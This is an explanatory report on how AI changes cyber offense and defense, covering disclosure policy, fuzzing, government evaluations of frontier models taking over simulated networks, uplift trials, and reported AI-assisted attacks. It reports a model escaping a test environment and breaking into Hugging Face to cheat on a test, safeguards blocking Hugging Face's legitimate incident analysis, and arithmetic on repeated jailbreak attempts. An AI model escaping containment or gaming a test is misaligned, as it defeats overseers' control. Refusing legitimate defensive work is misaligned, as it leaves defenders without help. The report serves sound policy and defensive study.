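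Ablon and Bogart found that their results could support either hoarding security flaws or disclosing them. There is a case for keeping a flaw secret whether flaws are plentiful or rare. If they are plentiful, fixing one barely protects anybody because an attacker can find another, and if they are rare, a rival is unlikely to find the same one. But if a rival who found it could do $2 billion of damage, even a 5.7% chance of that each year would mean an average loss of $114 million a year, borne by the public rather than the agency that benefits from the secret.

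### Who decides whether to disclose

The US government weighs these interests in what it calls the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, from a security newsletter, describes the steps in the process's 2010 charter:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
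2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies on the board, which include the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive work. If they can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out.
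5. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it looks at the decision again every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organizations or limiting how agencies may exploit the flaw.

At first, the government mostly did not follow the process. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and not in the way the charter required. The government revealed the process in 2014 while denying that it had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A revised charter in 2017 gave priority to the public's interest in fixing flaws unless there is an overriding reason to keep one secret.

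Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process, but the public can't check this. The only annual figure Zero Day could find is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which lists 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had reviewed the other ten in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give a figure for how many flaws the government kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 have been patched.

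The published figure is consistent with agencies disclosing 90% of that year's new submissions, which would mean they reviewed about 32 flaws and kept three, or disclosing half, which would mean they reviewed 58 and kept 29. The ten older flaws may be weak evidence against the 90% rate, since an agency that keeps three a year needs more than three years to collect ten. But the board may have kept more in the past, or officials may count a flaw as disclosed even if they used it for years beforehand.

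The 90% also leaves out flaws that never reach the board. An agency doesn't have to submit a flaw that it bought under a nondisclosure agreement, or one that a foreign government shared under a formal understanding. These exemptions could cover much of what brokers sell. Except for the reporting requirement, the process is policy and not law, so a president can change it. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that it needs to change because AI is about to uncover so many flaws.

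### The 90% that went to offense

Federal spending suggests the opposite priority. In March 2017, senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90% of all federal spending on cyber programs went to offense. Fortune carried the story as *The WikiLeaks Hacking Dump Exposed a Big Disconnect Over Cyber Security* (2017). Rick Ledgett, the NSA's departing deputy director, confirmed the figure in an interview and agreed that it was lopsided.

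The officials defined offense broadly, to include breaking into adversaries' computers, developing ways to disable infrastructure, and listening to communications. Listening to communications is espionage, and some of it may not involve hacking. For example, an agency can record a foreign general's radio calls without damaging or breaking into anything.

The other budget figures in the story also suggest that the 90% share for offense is only approximate. The administration had proposed about $1.5 billion for cyber defense at the Department of Homeland Security. Leaked documents showed a secret intelligence budget of about $50 billion in 2013, of which 8%, or $4 billion, went to "enhanced cyber security". If both amounts count as defense and make up 10% of cyber spending, offense would have received $49.5 billion. That can't be right, because it is about the size of the whole secret budget,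 which also paid for spies and satellites. Either the officials didn't count all of the $5.5 billion as defense, or the true share was lower than 90%.

The figure is good evidence that the federal government spent much more on getting into computers than on protecting them, though it excludes spending by companies, which pay for most of their own protection. The same story reported that the CIA had known for more than a year how to exploit flaws in Cisco's network switches. Cisco learned about the flaws from WikiLeaks, and its engineers then worked around the clock on the problem, which affected more than 300 products.

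### Bounties and brokers

Software companies compete with brokers by paying bounties to people who report flaws. Prices for iPhone attacks at Crowdfense, a broker, start at $5 million, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which collected public price lists in early 2026. Apple pays its top bounty of $2 million for an attack that needs no action by the victim and reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system. It pays only $350,000 if the attack doesn't reach the kernel. Bonuses, such as one for defeating the extra protections of Lockdown Mode, can raise the total above $5 million. So a researcher with an exceptional attack may now earn about as much from Apple as from the low end of Crowdfense's range.

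The gap looks wider for Android, where Crowdfense's price is about eight times the $605,000 Google paid for a chain of five flaws in 2022. That payment was a record at the time, according to ForkLog.

Most bounties are much smaller than the headline amounts. Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, according to a company post quoted in Wynne's *Apple Security Bounty doubles top exploit chain award to $2 million*. That averages about $44,000 per researcher.

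Brokers may pay more or less than their public price lists show. SecurityWeek reports that the head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker that was advertising up to $20 million in 2023, said its competitors probably paid more than they listed. Other brokers may not have the money they offer. Krebs on Security (2026) found that a startup offering million-dollar payouts belonged to two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

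Bounties have one advantage over secret sales, where buyers often can't inspect an exploit before paying. Apple has introduced Target Flags, which let researchers prove that an attack works, and it pays for those reports before a fix is ready. Researchers who take the bounty therefore get paid quickly by a buyer they can easily trust. This probably attracts many people who would never sell to a broker anyway, but it may not persuade someone with a $7 million offer.

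### Fuzzing

Fuzzing shows how a tool that helps attackers can become a routine public defense. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it fail. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students try this in 1988 with random characters. The students crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tested.

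Random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a video player opens a file only if it begins with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Later fuzzers solve this by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. If the player checks the bytes one at a time, an input with the correct first byte reaches code that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer saves that input and makes small changes to it until one gets past the second check, and so on. If each attempt changes one of the four bytes at random, the fuzzer needs about 1,000 attempts for each check, or about 4,000 in all. AFL, a free fuzzer released in 2013, made this method popular. Testers also add code that stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside its allotted memory, to catch mistakes that wouldn't otherwise cause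 a crash.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL that let an attacker make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords, while the server kept running normally. The bug was there for two years before researchers found it in 2014. The following year Hanno Böck, a German journalist, showed that the fuzzer AFL, combined with a memory checker, could find it in about six hours.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed. Volunteers who maintain important free software write a short program that passes test inputs to their code. Google runs fuzzers on it continuously, for free and on its own computers, and privately sends the maintainers any input that causes a failure. It publishes the details after the fix, or after 90 days if there isn't one. By 2025, the service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects, according to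 Google.

Attackers could download the same fuzzers, and many did. But defenders could test each change before most users had installed it, and one fix protected everyone who updated. Google also paid for the computers that ran the tests. It could justify the cost without charging anyone because it uses a lot of this free software in its own products.

Fuzzing didn't end the market for exploits. It is good at finding memory errors, but an input that lets one customer read another's bills may not cause a failure the fuzzer can detect. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the secret and public markets rarely held the same flaws partly because people in each used different techniques, and fuzzing often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does. Defenders could therefore fix thousands of flaws and still miss most of those an agency had collected.

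### What the precedent predicts for AI

If AI follows the same course, governments will pay for offensive use early and keep much of what they find to themselves. Public protection will catch up where a rich company depends on the software and can run the tools before attackers do. The number of known flaws should jump at first, as it did with fuzzing, then settle as the easy ones disappear. The jump has already happened, with monthly disclosures doubling in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

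Reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code, was a scarce skill and slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro made it available to many people. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* suggests that AI could do the same for finding flaws, for defenders as well as attackers.

However, the low rate of rediscovery may not last. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that somebody could find, and an agency holds ten of them. If the maintainers find and fix 57 at random each year, the agency loses about one flaw every two years. If AI lets them fix 500 a year, the agency loses five in the first year. It could lose more than five, because agencies and maintainers who use similar models may also tend to find the same flaws. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues, in an analysis that Ofonagoro describes, that defenders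 might eventually shrink the supply of exploits this way.

But if the program contains 100,000 findable flaws, fixing 500 a year would almost never remove one of the agency's ten. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that the outcome depends on how many flaws there are and how easy they are to find, which it treats as an open question. Chauvin expects AI to search software thoroughly enough to favor defenders in the long run, but expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because fixes will reach users too slowly.

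A fuzzer finds an input that makes a program fail, but an expert then had to build the exploit, which took a median of 22 days in RAND's data. AI can do both jobs, so the same tool that helps a maintainer find a flaw also saves an attacker most of that work. Access also differs, because anyone could download the fuzzer AFL, while the companies that own the strongest models decide who may use them.

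The change may also be much faster this time. It took 24 years to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to the relaxed export rules, and 28 to get from Miller's experiment to OSS-Fuzz. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a security researcher, predicted that coding agents would transform the economics of exploits within months, as "a step function" rather than gradually. Institutions that took decades to adapt to encryption and fuzzing may not have that long to adapt to coding agents.

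These precedents are better evidence about defense than about public knowledge in general. Google paid for OSS-Fuzz because it relied on the software being tested, and software companies fought for encryption because they wanted to sell it. It is harder to think of a rich company that needs everyone to have good cholera forecasts, although an insurer might come close.

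## How much has AI raised the ability to attack computer systems?

By December 2026 the strongest AI models could take over a simulated company network by themselves. The effect on real attacks is less clear because the measurements conflict. Government testers found a very large increase in what models can do alone, but people using older models benefited little in a randomized trial. Reports of real attacks involving AI have more than doubled in a year, but the attacks that British officials have examined mostly exploit old weaknesses.

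### Time horizons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. One of its measures is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how its researchers calculate this:

1. They collect self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
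2. They give each task a length. For over a third of the tasks, they timed human experts. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take.
3. They let each model attempt the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.
4. From the success rates, they estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
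5. They fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

Suppose a model solves nearly all the tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80% of those that take 16 minutes, and a third of those that take two hours. Its time horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes. AISI estimates the same horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The horizon measures how long the tasks take an expert, and the model may take more or less time.

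In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The revision raised the estimated yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to almost 6.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because the test is no longer hard enough. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

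Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 23 months at 4.7 months each. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend, models should have reached eight hours in about August 2027. AISI reported its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 16 months earlier.

These estimates are rougher than a figure like 4.7 months suggests. Few people have attempted the longest tasks, so nobody knows precisely how long those take an expert, and six tasks is a small sample. But the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. AISI also used results from METR, a research nonprofit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks. The two rates would be similar if hacking ability comes mostly from general improvements in coding, as Anthropic's researchers say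 it did for Mythos Preview.

The token limit makes all the models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

### Attacks from start to finish

A real attack is a long series of tasks, and one failure can end it. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for practicing or testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network and takes 32 steps to complete. A model that had a 90% chance of completing each step and could not retry would finish all 32 about 3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need a better than 98% chance at each step, or be good at recovering from mistakes.

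In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones". AISI then tested a newer version, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to finish another range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better.

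Both ranges were easy in some ways. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens or less and thinks the models would probably have done better with more.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organizations on security, helped review the design. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to know whether models could discover a route themselves.

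AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models AISI tested solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research computers and gave it no further help. The medians come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

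| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

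Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%, since a model with a 78% rate would manage that only about 5% of the time. AISI says that the models also went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the systems they met, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

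GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A fair comparison would be with the time that human attackers need. Some news stories instead compared the run with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the network.

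AISI ran the tests without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions of its models, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one answer. But a trick that fails once will often keep failing, repeated attempts may alert OpenAI, and an attack on a whole network needs many answers. So the safeguards are probably a real obstacle for most criminals, though they wouldn't stop anyone with an unrestricted copy of the model.

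Zero Energy also had no security team or AI system watching for intruders or trying to throw them out, only automated protection on its computers. This matters because models don't seem to be improving very quickly at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On avoiding detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%.

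A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in from the outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

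Several smaller differences between the simulation and a real company's network make the result harder to apply to real companies. AISI had to turn off one of Windows's protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security fixes issued since September. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer careless employees and forgotten machines to exploit.

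Other features of the test limited what the models could do. The models had no internet access or human partner, and AISI didn't look for the best tools or the largest useful budget for them. AISI therefore calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling."

The result also supports OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Irregular was more cautious, concluding that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests may have used different standards for "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but the setup mistake and one disabled protection made it less secure than AISI had intended.

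### People working with AI

AISI commissioned RAND to run the best experiment on how much AI can help a human attacker, which the Zero Energy test didn't measure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used older models than the Zero Energy test. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges. The experimenters randomly gave half of them access to AI, so a clear difference in results between the two groups would probably be due to the AI. Researchers call this difference *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

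Three of the challenges simulated an attack from start to finish. AI's improvement to people's success at these was mostly not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the differences. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of people with a technical background by 5 points. The gap would make sense if AI mainly supplies knowledge that technical people already have. Most of the benefit to novices came in the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

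A trial of this size could easily miss a fairly large effect. Suppose there were 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about 30% finished the easiest attack. The margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points, so a measured uplift of 18 points would be compatible with anything from a slight harm to an uplift of 38 points. Detecting an 18-point effect reliably would take about 100 novices in each group, which is more people than the whole trial had. AI may therefore have helped these participants, but it is unlikely that AI from 2025 turned most novices into competent attackers, since hardly anyone finished the harder attacks.

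Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer at least once, and one in five of the whole group had to follow up three or more times.

The trial can't show conclusively how much AI helps attackers in late 2026, mainly because participants used older models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest of these came out in August 2025, about 15 months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about ninefold over that period, and the actual increase was apparently larger.

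The way people use the models has changed too. The trial measured how much an AI assistant improves a person's performance. An agent that can attack a whole network alone might greatly help even someone with no skill, because its user doesn't have to get better at anything. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, so the trial also couldn't show whether AI helps people who are already near that level to do more. A repeat with current models might find a large uplift, or might find that stronger safeguards cancel much of it.

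### Reported attacks

Because real attackers don't take part in trials, the evidence about them comes from what victims, security companies, AI developers and governments choose to publish. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of these reports, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which somebody said, or credibly suspected, that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did part of the attack itself | Share |
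|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 200 reported attacks, two and a half times as many as 2025. The total includes frauds in which criminals used AI to imitate somebody's voice or face, as well as break-ins. Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself, which are closer to ordinary hacking, increased sixfold. The AI ran on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases, and in 197 it just assisted a person.

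The database grades each case by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI:

- It calls 146 cases "confirmed", because the AI's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator said so and had evidence such as usage records.
- It calls 110 "strong", because a credible security company or agency inferred it from traces such as the style of the code.
- It calls 33 "suspected", because the evidence was thin or second-hand, or was only the attacker's own claim.

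Even a confirmed case may depend on a single organization's account. Only 57 of the attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. For many of the others, the report comes from a company that sells security products or AI models and may have commercial reasons to publicize some cases and not others.

The bigger problem is that the database counts reports, not attacks. If there were 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in both 2025 and 2026, but investigators recognized and wrote up 8% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the count would rise from 80 to 200 without any increase in attacks. That is almost exactly the rise the database seems to be showing. More attention to AI could easily increase the share of attacks that get reported. It is less likely to explain why AI's role within the reported attacks grew so much, although journalists and security companies may find an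 attack by an autonomous agent more interesting to write about.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on dozens of organizations. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) records that the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the hackers got into some of their targets. But according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the campaign still required "a ton of human work". Both can be true, because if a campaign takes 1,000 hours of work and AI does 85% of it, people still have to do 150 hours, probably including many of the hardest decisions. The same team could then run more than six such campaigns in the time one used to take.

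In May 2026, Google disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to find a zero-day in a popular system administration tool and write an exploit for it, which the group planned to use against many victims. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind. Part of the evidence that AI was used is that the code contained tidy explanatory notes and other patterns typical of AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* usually grades this kind of inference as strong.

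A campaign that began on September 25, 2026 shows how cheap attacks can become. A hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites and left them unattended for several weeks. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, according to Reuters reporting cited by Forlini (2026) in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or about $4 for each site the agents tried and $50 for each company they broke into. About 92% of the attempts failed, but the low cost of each attempt made those failures matter little.

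Government agencies see attacks that never become public. In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive warned that an unprecedented rise in attacks might come within months, though experts had still not seen one in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

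The NCSC's statements are compatible, because existing attackers may have started using AI without the total number of attacks changing much. Investigators may also take weeks to establish that an attacker used AI.

The NCSC added that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the AI tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people, cost little and were fairly easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

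### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from timing and access. AISI tested the strongest models of November 2026 with safeguards off, while RAND's participants used 2025 models with safeguards on. Real attackers are somewhere in between. The NCSC says they mostly use either cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which trail the best closed models by some months, or closed models accessed through illegal resellers.

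Real attackers also choose their targets. AISI told its models to break into one particular network, so they had to keep trying until they got in. A criminal with 1,200 possible victims can give up on the 1,100 that resist. AI makes it much easier to try them all, so its first effect would likely be more attacks on organizations that have neglected basic security. The NCSC has seen roughly this pattern. Even the strongest models often take the easy route when there is one. Over the summer, models from four leading developers reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

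The difference in cost between easy targets and well-protected companies is too small to explain why criminals leave the latter alone. Break-ins in the September campaign cost about $50 each, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. For an attacker who could get the same results, a well-protected company would be the better target if its secrets were worth more than about 3.4 times as much as an easy victim's. Many companies' research must be worth far more than that. The reason is probably that attackers can't yet use the strongest models freely, or that they fear a security team would catch them. The $168 also leaves out the cost of getting the first foothold, which the models got for free because of the setup mistake.

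If access is the main obstacle, attacks on well-protected networks should become more common once models as good as Astra are available without effective safeguards. If active defenders are the main obstacle, these attacks should stay rare until models get better at avoiding detection. Nobody has published a test of the Astra models against a security team that is actively defending a network, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

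Some attacks on well-protected networks may also have gone unreported. An intelligence agency that used a strong model to break into one would try hard not to be noticed, and a victim that did notice might keep the attack secret. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks aren't happening.

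## Do attackers or defenders benefit first from AI that can hack?

The companies that own the strongest AI models have let selected defenders use them before the public could. Those defenders have found tens of thousands of possible flaws but have fixed far fewer, at least in free software. Their lead is also short, because models that anyone can download reach similar hacking ability about four to seven months later.

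### Who gets the strongest models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It started Project Glasswing to let chosen organizations use the model to secure important software. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access, according to Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

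*Differential access* means giving chosen users, usually defenders, a capability before others get it. A program's maintainers can then fix a flaw before an attacker with a similar model finds it.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme vets people who want to use its stronger security tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. In June OpenAI also made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

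Vetting can shut out a defender who hasn't registered before an attack begins. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It had to use Chinese open-weight models instead, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

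### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure does not show how many were fixed. Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

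Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. The table shows the status of its findings as of November 2, 2026, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The number of fixes comes from a report four weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
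| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 629 |

Experts had reviewed about 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 12% of those reported to them. The stages overlap a little because some maintainers ask for reports before anyone has reviewed them.

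Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calls the results a staggering failure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares the 217 findings that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed with all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The count of 217 is also probably too low. Garrity found 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and Anthropic said in May that it misses some fixes because maintainers don't announce them.

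Even 12% is low, though. In May, Anthropic could point out that most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day deadline. By November, some serious flaws had passed that deadline without a public report, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic now offers a free scanner that sends findings to projects without human review. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all low severity.

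Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In its first three weeks, an Anthropic product for scanning company software helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws, using a model weaker than Mythos Preview. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and several told Anthropic they were overloaded. Some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Free use of the model makes up 96% of the $104 million that Anthropic promised, so most of the money doesn't pay for more volunteers. The model can write patches as well as find flaws, but somebody who knows the project still has to decide whether a patch is safe. If maintainers received the whole $4 million in donations, they would get about $790 for each flaw that Anthropic had reported to them by November.

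### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, watch how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Differential access therefore works only until an open-weight model becomes good enough at hacking.

AISI measured the delay in mid-2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that did equally well and counted the months between their releases. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

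In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag at six to seven months, using an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, the research group where both work. This estimate agrees with the upper part of AISI's range, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from quoting only AISI's four months. Open-weight models seem to be further behind on network attacks, which require carrying out a plan over dozens of steps, than on short tasks that test one skill at a time.

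The two estimates also cover different models, as Lee and Barry measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Closed models had meanwhile improved sharply with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would improve as much.

The gap in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is about 41%.

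Attackers may benefit from a model before it is equally good at every hacking task. GLM-5.3 did better than the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known flaws, but worse on a test of building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, so its score on the first test may exaggerate its general ability.

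In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial reason to call Z.ai's models dangerous. But if they are right, attackers got this ability sooner than Anthropic expected. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, let selected security partners test it, and planned to release the weights two weeks later.

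A few months' lead over attackers helps an organization mainly if it can repair its software in that time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, and someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can't use any of them against a person with an up-to-date browser. Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, therefore went too far in arguing in June that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos Preview moot.

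### When more investment helps the defender

The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more, the increase tends to favor attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high.

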